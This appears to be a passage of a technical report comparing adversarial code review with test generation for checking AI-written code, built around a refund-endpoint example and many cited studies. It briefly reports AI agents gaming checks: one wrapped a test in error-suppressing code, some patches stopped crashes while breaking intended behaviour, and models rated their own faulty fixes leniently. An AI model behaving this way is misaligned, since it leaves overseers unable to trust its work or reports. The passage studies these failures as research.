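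The models may not have reported the thundering herd in the open reviews because it never came up in their reasoning, or because it came up and they left it out, since nothing suggested that the code would serve more than ten people. If they left it out, their threshold for reporting a problem was too high for a company's checkout page, though perhaps about right for a hobby project, and a suspicious prompt could well help. If it never came up, lowering the threshold would produce more complaints about things the models had already identified, but still not reveal the herd. A directed question works in both cases.

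The experiment also lacks a control on sound code, so it doesn't show whether a model would report a serious failure when asked what happens if 1,000 clients call a wrapper that already has random waits. A fuller test would use three prompts (open, suspicious with no named condition, and directed) on wrappers with and without random waits.

Giving each reviewer a role, such as the maintenance programmer or the customer, is a middle course between general suspicion and a directed question. KatanaLarp takes the idea from *Code Complete*, a programming handbook. A reviewer told to read the refund endpoint as the engineer who will be woken at night when it fails has a reason to think about servers, even though nobody has mentioned that there is more than one. The article does not measure how well this works with models.

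The practical difficulty for a team is knowing which question to ask. A developer who thinks to ask about a second server has nearly found the double payment already. But the team can write the questions once and reuse them, because many programs will have to handle two servers, a very large table or a burst of traffic.

### Flaws in applications built by AI

Errors that take wider knowledge to find are also common in what models write. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026) covers 28 applications examined by Theori, the security company that sells the Xint code scanner. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 small applications from scratch. The other was a large content management system, used to run websites, that AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Theori expected many injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's input as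 code or commands. The counts below combine Theori's two injection categories.

| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Content management system |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Authorization | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Injection | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |
| All verified flaws | 196 | 238 |

Injection was rare in the small applications but made up about a sixth of the flaws in the large system, so Theori's summary that it barely showed up fits only the small ones. The most common type overall was resource exhaustion, where a user can make the server do so much work that it slows down or fails, for example because nothing limits the number of requests. Authorization flaws let users see or change things they have no right to. The models usually included a check that a person editing a post had written it, but in the large system they let the manager of one message board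 edit another board.

In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, explained the pattern by how much context each flaw requires. The well-documented flaws are simple, and one line is often enough to see and fix them. To spot resource exhaustion, a model must know how many requests the service should handle, and that number often isn't in the code. In the first table's terms, a reviewer needs only the text to find many injection flaws, the rest of the system to find authorization flaws in a large application, and knowledge of use to find resource exhaustion.

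This evidence concerns the errors that models make while writing, and it applies to reviewers only indirectly, on the assumption that a reviewer lacks the same context as the writer. Xint found all of these flaws by scanning source code, so a specialised checker can find some of them, but nobody knows how many it missed. The worst errors are not always the ones that need the most context. In the small applications, 11 of the 23 critical flaws were exposed secrets, such as a default signing key left in the code. An ordinary test would not reveal these, because the application runs just as well with the default key, but a suspicious reader could find them from the code alone.

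The scans first produced 8,827 detections, which Theori merged into 513 distinct findings. Verification removed another 79, leaving 434 verified flaws, for a precision of about 85%. Most of the reduction therefore came from merging duplicates rather than rejecting false alarms. It is less clear how strict the verification was. Theori writes in one place that it proved the 434 flaws exploitable and in another that they are not exploit-proven, because it confirmed them from the code without running live attacks.

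### Errors that leave no text behind

Omissions occur in every row of the first table. The retry wrapper lacks a random wait, and the small applications lack a request limit. As with the missing ledger entry, someone who reads the artifact line by line sees nothing that would prompt a question about these omissions.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, isolated this difficulty with a task that needs no expertise. They gave models a document (a poem, a sequence of numbers or a code change from GitHub) and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this instantly. The researchers scored 14 models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so that a model can't score well by listing everything.

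Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best score on the code changes, at 40%. The same model scored 96% on the number sequences, possibly because many of them rose or fell in regular steps, so a reader could work out what should come next.

To find out whether omissions were the problem, Fu and colleagues also tested three models on finding inserted lines. All three scored at least 86% on the code changes. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and stood out in code. The researchers also put a marker wherever a line was missing, which raised scores by 35.7% on average. They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to earlier pieces, since a gap contains no text to relate to. The improvement is consistent with that explanation, but the markers also show the model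 where to look, much as a directed question does. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may do much better, but noticing that something is missing is still a different task from finding something odd.

Ordinary reviews have no complete original to compare with. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this with answer keys, which list every answer a grader should accept. They planted wrong entries in some keys and omissions in others. The reviewing models, mostly smaller open ones, detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions. After the researchers subtracted the rate of complaints about correct keys, detection was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for omissions, and the second figure could be due to chance. A reviewer like this can make a key worse, because it removes entries but rarely adds any, and each correct entry it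 removes by mistake becomes another omission.

### Missing facts in medical notes

The most thorough recent test concerns software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which a second model often checks against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 293 notes that each lacked one fact from the consultation and 202 that each contained one added or altered fact. They compared each with a sound version of the same note and tested eight checker designs, all using the same GPT model without extended reasoning.

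Given both versions of a note, the checkers scored the one with an added or altered fact lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting each tie as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Four of the designs checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, so it's unsurprising that they missed omissions. The other four also checked whether anything important was missing, but their range was still only 54% to 63%.

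Asking about completeness mainly lowered the threshold for flagging a note. Two of those designs, which returned a pass or fail on one note at a time, flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact but also 32% of the sound ones, for a d′ of about 0.25. The result didn't depend entirely on the wording. In a different checker that Fox's team already used, an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to only 26%, without raising false alarms above their existing 12%.

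Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues built a system that listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked the note for each fact and flagged it if a critical one was missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that told the model to make such a list and work through it, with extended reasoning turned on, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. For both, d′ works out to about 1.2, so these checkers were more sensitive. Making the list is a small generation pass, and it replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a separate check for each fact.

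Extended reasoning alone helped less with omissions than the listing system did. On a smaller set of notes, it raised a plain checker's score on omissions from 57% to 67% in the paired comparison, while the listing system reached 79% without it. Extended reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered facts, so the gap between those errors and omissions did not close.

Even the best method missed most of the omissions, and it did worst when the note mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere. For example, a note might leave an examination finding out of its proper section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The single prompt caught only 4 of 57 such cases.

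Most of the model's criticisms of summaries in OpenAI's 2022 experiment did concern something left out, probably because it is easy to complain that something is missing. Every document leaves out nearly everything, so the complaint is almost always true and often unimportant. One simple checker that Fox and colleagues tried listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them. It flagged 99% of the sound notes. Deciding which omissions matter is the difficult part, and the checker needs a requirement to do it. The refund endpoint is an easy case because its specification has only two items, and a checker that goes through them one by one will reach the ledger.

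### What people found by reading and testing

People may not share the models' difficulty in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as factual mistakes. Their task was different from the models', so the comparison is only rough.

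An older experiment on software gives more detail. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for 34 faults in four programs. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, the person worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into an account of the whole, and compared the account with the specification.
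- In functional testing, the person wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code.
- In structural testing, the person wrote tests from the code so that every statement ran at least once, and only then received the specification to judge the results.

The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They were mostly accustomed to functional testing and believed it worked best. Among the students, reading had no clear advantage over functional testing.

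Across all participants, readers found about 56% of the omissions and 54% of the errors of commission, so they were no worse at noticing what was missing. Functional testers, who like the readers had the specification from the start, found 61% of the omissions. Structural testers found 39%, and 44% of them found no omissions in the program they tested, which fits the warning from Myers and colleagues about missing paths.

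The methods also differed in the other faults they caught. Readers found 47% of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, compared with 31% for functional testers and 25% for structural testers. Functional testers did best on control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, finding 67% compared with 43% for readers. The readers' advantage on interface faults may be partly due to the particular programs used. Six of the thirteen interface faults were in one small program for handling lists and look like the same off-by-one mistake repeated, so a reader who noticed it once could report several faults.

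Basili and Selby's readers had a procedure to follow, which is very different from being told to assume that the program is wrong. Their procedure closely resembles Jin and Chen's prompt for comparing a description of the task with a description of the code. Among the professionals, the readers were also better at estimating what share of the faults they had found. Their estimates correlated strongly with the actual share (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates did not correlate with it at all.

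The programs were at most 365 lines long, and everyone judged them against a written specification. So the experiment can't show how well people would find a defect outside the specification, like the double payment.

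## Which errors does generating for coverage catch, and how do the two compare?

The errors a generation pass can catch depend on where its new material comes from. Tests and checklists based on the requirement are good at exposing a wrong limit or a missing ledger entry, but tests based on the faulty code mostly repeat its faults. When nobody has written down the rule that the code breaks, models that read the code have found more bugs than models that generate inputs for it, although the most direct evidence covers only 21 bugs.

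### Tests from the code and tests from the requirement

Suppose a team gives a model the refund endpoint without the specification and asks for tests of the approval limit. The model has only the code to go by, so it might write the first pair of tests below. With the specification, it would write the second pair. (Here `order()` creates a new paid order.)

```
# written from the code
assert refund(order(), 5000, False) == "done"
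assert refund(order(), 5001, False) == "needs approval"

# written from the requirement
assert refund(order(), 500, False) == "done"
assert refund(order(), 501, False) == "needs approval"
```

The endpoint passes both tests written from the code. They look thorough because they cover amounts on either side of the limit, but they are based on the faulty limit in the code. The endpoint fails the last test, which was written from the requirement. When a programmer later corrects the limit to 500, the first test will fail, making the correction look like a mistake.

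Such tests can still reveal later changes that accidentally alter the program's behaviour, because they record what it does today. Tests for that purpose should pass when first run, but a test can find a fault in today's code only by failing. If a team discards every failing test as broken, it will keep only the tests that agree with the code, even where the code is wrong.

Measuring coverage, which in testing often means the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem. A few more tests like the first pair would bring the refund endpoint's coverage to 100%, but the ledger entry would still be missing.

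### Rules that should hold for every input

A handful of test amounts leaves most amounts untried. In property-based testing, the tester instead states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates inputs to find one that breaks it. Two rules for the endpoint are that no refund above $500 goes out without approval and that every refund adds one entry to the ledger. A tool that tries a few hundred amounts spread over several thousand dollars will almost certainly hit one that breaks the approval rule, and any successful refund breaks the ledger rule.

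*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that looks for such rules by itself. It reads a function, its documentation and the code that calls it, proposes rules the function should obey, and writes tests for them. It then assesses whether the function or the test is at fault in each failure, and whether each passing test was too easy. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a passing test in code that suppressed errors. Without the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

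The best rules came from outside the code. For example, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. The agent took this rule from mathematics, tested the function against it, and got negative numbers. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

The agent wrote 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues examined 50 of them and judged 56% to be real bugs, with 32% both real and worth reporting. Among the reports that a model ranked highest, 86% were real. (The researchers picked the 50 by hand and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an old model, so these are rough guides to what such an agent would do now.)

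A generation pass also raises false alarms, but unlike a hostile reviewer's, they come from testing against a wrong expectation. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned dates that weren't Sundays, but the function was using the Julian calendar for those years, as the maintainers intended. More testing could not have revealed the mistake, because every test would have used the same wrong rule.

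### Why more tests stop helping

Models also tend to get expected results wrong when they write whole tests from a task description. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming-contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong solutions each, all submitted by contestants. They had three older open models write 50 tests per problem. Few of the tests passed a check against a correct solution. The test sets often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught every known wrong solution on fewer than 10% of the problems.

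Ma and colleagues argue that tests written by models reflect the mistakes models make. Test sets built mainly from model-written material missed faults in human-written programs far more often than in model-written ones. The models' mistakes also clustered tightly, while the human mistakes were scattered.

The models' solutions also did much better on tests the models had written than on the contests' official tests, which makes that result less reassuring than it may sound to someone who only wants to check AI-written code. Some of this gap must come from weak tests, which let anyone's mistakes through. Any part of the gap that comes from a misunderstanding shared by the solutions and the tests is more worrying. A model that reads "above $500" as "$500 or more" can put the same misreading into the endpoint and its tests, and the endpoint will then pass.

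One remedy is to generate only the inputs and to run a correct solution to get the expected outputs. This removes the wrong expectations, and random inputs cost almost nothing, so a tester can use thousands. Yet Ma and colleagues found that the detection rate levelled off below 100%. They explain this by treating tests as correlated, in that tests which resemble each other tend to catch the same faults. If each test has an average chance p of exposing a fault, and the average correlation between tests is ρ, then n tests are worth only about

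n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many tests there are, the detection rate can't exceed roughly 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, fifty independent tests would catch 99.5% of the faults. Fifty correlated tests are worth about 8.5 independent ones and catch 59%. A thousand correlated tests catch about 65%, which is also the ceiling. The formula is an approximation, but a simple example shows why there is a ceiling. A generator that only produces refunds of $1 to $400 will never reveal the wrong limit, however many tests it produces.

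This affects benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, which scores models on programming problems using generated inputs of this kind. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed its tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

Their own method, SAGA, gives a model both correct and incorrect human solutions and has it write test inputs that target the differences between them. It caught about 91% of the wrong solutions, but at least one wrong solution still passed on two thirds of the problems.

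### Agents that write tests for code they never see

Newer agents do better and can improve on tests that experts wrote. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted because they passed all of its hidden tests. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent received the problem statement and one correct human solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs designed to break wrong programs. It never saw the accepted programs. An agent running GPT-5.4 proved 589 of them wrong, and five agents together proved at least 906 wrong, or 4.4%.

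This combines an adversarial goal with a generation pass. The agent tries to defeat any wrong solution someone might write, and a fault shows up when a program's output differs from the expected output.

Most of the work was deciding whether a difference was a real fault. For each input, eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output, and a separate program, written from the problem statement alone, checked that the input was legal. Without such checks, many false alarms would have counted as faults. Of 729 reproducible failures that the GPT-5.4 agent's tests produced, 140 were false alarms. In 125 of these, nearly all on one problem, a larger vote among accepted programs contradicted the expected output. The other 15 were rounding differences. Across the five agents, Xie and colleagues also discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs. Similarly, a test with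 a negative amount would make the refund endpoint misbehave, but other code already blocks negative amounts.

Only 44 of the 589 faulty programs crashed. The other 545 ran normally and gave a wrong answer, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed 93% of the faulty programs.

The official tests were still slightly better overall. They caught 93.6% of the 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, while the five agents caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The same number of random inputs caught almost 11 percentage points less than the official tests. Random inputs do well at first because many wrong programs fail on almost any input. In another set of problems, a single random input was about twice as effective as a single input from an agent. But after the easy faults had been caught, each further input from the agent added nearly six times as much as another random one.

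Xie and colleagues also tested programs written by models. On 41 new problems from the site Codeforces, 596 model-written solutions passed the sample tests that contestants can see. Six ways of building tests, taken together, exposed 63 of these as faulty. An agent's tests caught 95% of the 63, compared with 81% for the best earlier method. (Faults that none of the six methods exposed don't enter into these percentages.)

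All of this requires several correct solutions to supply the expected answers. A contest site has thousands of them, but the shop that wants to check its refund endpoint has none, which is why it asked a model to write one.

### A second solution and an input that separates the two

A checker who has no known correct solution can write a second solution and compare the two. If the two versions of the refund endpoint were written independently and agree everywhere, that is some evidence that both are right. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely both versions are to contain the same mistake.

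Xie and colleagues had a panel of model-written solutions vote on the right output for 1,795 inputs. In 15 cases, several solutions shared a wrong answer and outvoted the correct one from the human solutions. That is less than 1% of the inputs, and these solutions had already passed the sample tests. But a wrong majority looks just like a right one, so these errors can't be detected from the vote alone.

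The comparison also needs an input on which the versions behave differently. If the checker's own endpoint has the correct limit, the two versions differ only on unapproved refunds above $500 and up to $5,000. Writing a correct endpoint is easy, but it doesn't lead the checker to try one of those amounts unless the checker already suspects that the limit is wrong.

*VIBEPASS* (2026) tested this ability separately. Models received problems with model-written solutions that passed trivial tests but contained subtle faults. They had to produce a valid input on which the faulty solution and an accepted one would give different outputs and, in a further task, repair the fault. Success at finding such an input correlated almost perfectly with giving the right output for it (r = 0.98) and strongly predicted successful repair (r = 0.79). The paper concludes that difficulty reasoning about the particular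 fault limits models more than difficulty writing code or tests in general.

A model that can solve a problem therefore can't necessarily break a wrong solution to it. Solving the problem requires only one method that works, while breaking someone else's solution requires following a faulty method and finding where it goes wrong, which is much closer to what a reader does in an adversarial pass. The two passes work well together here, because a reader who suspects the limit can supply the $600 request, and running it on both versions shows whether the reader is right.

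### Lists of what should be there

A checklist of obligations drawn from the requirement needs no running code, so it also works for documents such as Fox and colleagues' medical notes.

For the refund endpoint, a checklist would easily catch the ledger entry error but is less certain to catch the limit error, because the code does contain an approval check and a hurried checker might tick the box without comparing the numbers. Tests are better than checklists for confirming that something works, since checklists are best for confirming that it exists.

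A list drawn from the specification won't cover the double payment. The checker could also list what payment endpoints usually need, which would probably include protection against duplicate requests. That list might also include currency conversion, partial refunds and other features this shop never wanted. Going beyond the specification can catch errors it leaves out, but someone has to decide which entries apply.

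### Four methods on the same 21 bugs

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs. A logic bug occurs when software breaks a rule, often an unwritten one, about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect.

The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, and 17 of them came from two projects, the database SQLite and the image library image-png. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the model, Claude Mythos 5, received the code from before the fix. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A bug counted as found if any input produced different results in the old and fixed versions.

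The four methods were:

- agentic code review, in which the model explores the code, forms guesses about bugs and tries them out;
- informal correctness proofs, in which it tries to argue that the code always obeys its rules, so that a gap in the argument points to a bug;
- fuzzing, in which a program runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs, with the model's help;
- symbolic execution, in which an engine treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each path.

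Each method ran once with the code alone and once with a statement of the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Code alone | Code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

With so few bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance. The two methods based on reading and reasoning about the code both worked, but fuzzing, which generates inputs in bulk, did not, and that gap is too large to be chance.

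Of the four, code review is the closest to an adversarial pass, and fuzzing is a fairly pure generation pass. The proofs are harder to classify, because writing one means trying to show that the code is right, which is the opposite of assuming it is wrong. Once the model had the rule, it found every bug. This suggests that a hostile stance matters little when the checker has an exact rule to check against, though all the code in this test was faulty and nobody varied the stance while keeping everything else the same.

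The models may have scored higher because they remembered some of the bugs. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed through 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model. In code review without the rule, Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, found 15 bugs, made up of ten of the other twelve but only five of these nine. The unfamiliar bugs may also have been harder to find. Five of nine is still a large improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found none.

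The comparison measures recall but hardly measures precision, because the model faced no penalty for a wrong guess among 1,000 inputs. The runs also found 316 other bugs in the old code, according to an AI judge. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known to the maintainers, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

### What the missing rule was worth

Giving the model the broken rule raised the number of bugs found from 11 to 20 with code review and from 8 to 21 with proofs. The simplest explanation is that the model had lacked an oracle. It could follow the code but didn't know what the code was supposed to do, so it couldn't recognise wrong behaviour. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that forming the hypothesis from source code alone remains a challenge.

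But the rule also worked as a hint. SQLite obeys a great many rules, and by supplying the one that was broken, the researchers told the model where to look as well as what counts as wrong, as KatanaLarp's directed questions do. A fairer test of the oracle alone would supply all of a project's important rules, including the broken one. The result would probably lie between the two columns, and a team could learn much more from it about the value of writing a full specification.

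Giving fuzzing the rule caught only one more bug, so an oracle isn't enough if the search never reaches the right input. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system, Code-Augur, that uses the oracle to guide the search. It turns the rules into checks inside the program and rewards the fuzzer for inputs that come closer to violating one, whereas an ordinary fuzzer waits for a crash. On two sets of known security bugs, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more than the best earlier agents. Anthropic's results came from different bugs, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that fuzzing does badly on logic bugs largely because ordinary fuzzers aren't steered towards them.

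Anthropic's researchers used informal proofs to find more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs can safely run inside the system's core, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. It probably helped that both programs exist to reject unsafe code, so they come with a clear rule that nothing unsafe should get through. A refund service has no such built-in rule, so somebody has to write one.

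### When the oracle is too weak

A weak oracle can do more harm than a missing one, because it lets wrong code pass. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study in which AI agents tried to fix 112 security bugs. The usual test of a fix is whether the input that crashed the program still crashes it. Fixes by the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. So about a third of the fixes that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests.

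For example, a bad fix for one bug in the language PHP made the program return an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also broke some calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both this fix and a correct one passed PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguished them. The maintainers' tests weren't fully reliable either. One agent wrote a correct fix along with its own test, but the benchmark counted the fix as a failure because the agent's test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

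Formal proofs, which a computer checks step by step, have the same weakness. A proof covers every input, so it avoids the ceiling on random tests, but as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*, it establishes only that a model of the program meets a stated specification. If someone wrote 5,000 in the specification, a proof would confirm that the refund endpoint is correct. The software that runs the proved code can also contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running a fuzzer on a compression program with a formal proof exposed a memory error in that software.

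Writing the formal version exposes bugs even if nobody finishes the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's code libraries and got 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on timing. They think this works because formalising forces people and models to make their assumptions explicit. Formalising is also getting quicker. Category Labs, which works on blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving that every accepted transaction can pay its fees, and estimates that the job would take less than one person-week with today's agents.

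### Bugs that don't crash, and bugs that depend on timing

Reading code can find many faults that fuzzers aren't designed to detect. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that read the code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% were of the types that fuzzers usually find, such as memory errors. In PHP, Java and Python programs, the most common problem was broken access control, another name for the authorization flaws that Theori found.

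The 8% doesn't measure how the methods would compare on code that hasn't been fuzzed. Fuzzers had been testing open-source projects since 2016 and had helped remove more than 10,000 flaws by 2023, so fewer of the bugs they find well were left. Outsiders also can't check NOVA's count, because the company hasn't named the affected projects. Still, a fuzzer would miss broken access control because the program runs normally even when, for example, the manager of one message board edits another.

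A test can catch that kind of fault if it logs in as the wrong manager and expects a refusal. Faults that depend on timing are harder to catch. The testing company Antithesis quotes SQLite's developers on a bug that had been in the database since 2010. It appeared only when two operations overlapped in a very narrow window, and the developers could never reproduce it in normal use. They had to add code that forced the overlap before they could confirm the fix.

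The double payment is a much easier case, since a customer can cause it by clicking twice. But a test that sends two requests may pass ten times and fail on the eleventh, depending on which server answers first. A reliable test has to pause one request after it reads the status and before it changes it, then let the other run. Only someone who already suspects the fault would write that test. Reading the code has an advantage here because the gap between those two lines is visible whether or not a test triggers the fault.

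### How far the two passes can be compared

Cost complicates all of these comparisons. Xie and colleagues compared an agent, which could run its tests and revise them, with a single request to the same model. With 50 inputs each, the agent caught 90% of the known faulty solutions and the single request caught 67%. Drawing the 50 inputs from four separate requests raised the figure to 79%, so about half of the agent's advantage could come from having more attempts. The researchers matched the number of inputs but not the money spent. Similarly, Anthropic's comparison gave every method three runs per bug, which doesn't equalise the computing used per run. Neither experiment shows whether a team with a fixed budget should spend its next dollar on another review or another batch of tests.

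These experiments also don't isolate the effect of the two instructions. A test that did would give one model the same faulty and sound artifacts and the same budget in two conditions, telling it in one to assume that the work is wrong and in the other to generate tests, a second solution or a checklist. Researchers would then compare recall and false alarms for each type of error. Anthropic's comparison comes closest, but its methods differed in their tools as well as their instructions, and it included no sound code.

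The table below therefore combines results from different models and tasks. "Measured" means an experiment or a large scan counted errors of that kind. "Inferred" means the entry is based on how the method works or on single cases.

| Type of error | Adversarial pass | Generation pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content that the requirement settles, such as the 5,000 limit | Catches much of it, with extra false alarms (measured, mostly with prompts that only hint at a fault) | Catches it if an input separates right from wrong behaviour (measured) |
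| Something the requirement asks for that is missing, such as the ledger entry | Misses most of it (measured for ordinary reviews, inferred for hostile ones) | A checklist catches more, but still a minority in medical notes (measured) |
| A broken rule that nobody wrote down | Code review caught about half of 21 bugs (measured, without a hostile instruction as such) | Fuzzing caught none of the 21 (measured) |
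| Crashes and memory errors | Catches some, share unknown (measured) | Fuzzing catches many, share unknown (measured) |
| Broken access control | Catches many, share unknown (measured) | Catches it only if a test attempts the forbidden action (inferred) |
| Failures that need two servers or unlucky timing | Open reviews usually miss them and directed questions expose them (measured); general suspicion probably helps less than a directed question (inferred) | Ordinary tests miss them, and tests that control the timing can catch them (inferred) |
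| A misunderstanding that the writer and the checker share | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it when the solutions agree on the same wrong answer (measured, in 15 cases) |
| Faults that don't change behaviour in a test, such as a default signing key left in the code | Can catch them from the text (inferred) | Misses them unless a checklist names them (inferred) |

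## Does it matter whether the checker is the same model?

A different model finds some errors that the original misses. But there is better evidence for reviewing the work outside the conversation that produced it and for using a more capable reviewer.

People who ask for "a second pair of eyes" often make several changes at once. Suppose the model that wrote the refund endpoint has just reviewed it in the same conversation and approved it. The shop could now

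- start a new conversation with the same model, so that the reviewer doesn't see how the code came about;
- withhold the requirements, so that the reviewer judges the code by itself;
- use a different model;
- use a stronger model.

A new conversation removes the model's earlier statements that the code works, but the model still has the same knowledge and tendencies. Withholding the requirements hides the $500 limit and the ledger. A different model may have information the first one lacked, such as that shops often run payment code on two servers. A stronger model may reason better about what happens when they do, even if it comes from the same developer. If the shop pastes the code into another developer's chatbot and learns about the double payment, the shop can't tell which of these changes helped.

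### Models that review their own answers

Early results on self-review were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, criticised the answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains, but their procedures used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the models never revised an answer that was already right.

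The same study compared criticism with plain repetition. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debating the math problems reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Voting is a kind of generation pass, so in this case producing more solutions worked better than arguing about the existing ones.

Developers now train models to correct themselves. One method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several turns, according to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). Self-review can also improve the output of recent models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own faulty programs and broke 6 working ones. But the reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, so the result does not show that a review in the original conversation would have worked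 as well.

Why would the conversation matter? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two positions. In one, the user's message contained a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

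If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Evidently, these models could correct many of the errors they left in their own replies.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through. Training one small model on 5,306 examples, most of which contained corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average without any training. Every test item contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Models trained to reason at length had a small or even negative blind spot.

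Because these errors were planted, the effect looks larger than it is in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model may miss the rest because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them, which a new conversation won't provide.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested self-review on code. GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software issues and rated each fix for correctness, and the projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated the fixes in a new conversation, a working fix outscored a faulty one 99% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 92% when the request for a rating came as a follow-up to writing the fix, and 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in the same response. If the ratings follow bell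 curves of equal width, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7, respectively. Staying in the conversation therefore made GPT-5 worse at telling working fixes from faulty ones and also more lenient, mainly toward the faulty ones.

In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written a piece of insecure code typically changed the average rating it gave the code by less than half a point out of ten. A team therefore needs to move the code into a new conversation but doesn't need to disguise where it came from.

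Khullar and colleagues also found that more reasoning did not consistently remove the bias. This seems to contradict Tsui's result for reasoning models, but Tsui measured whether a model recovers from an error while it is still answering, whereas Khullar's team measured whether it judges finished work accurately. A model could be good at the first task and still overrate work it has just finished.

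### Why different models can miss the same error

A new conversation doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a model that misreads the refund limit when it writes the endpoint may misread it again when it reviews the code. A model from another company could make the same mistake, since it probably learned from much of the same public text and code.

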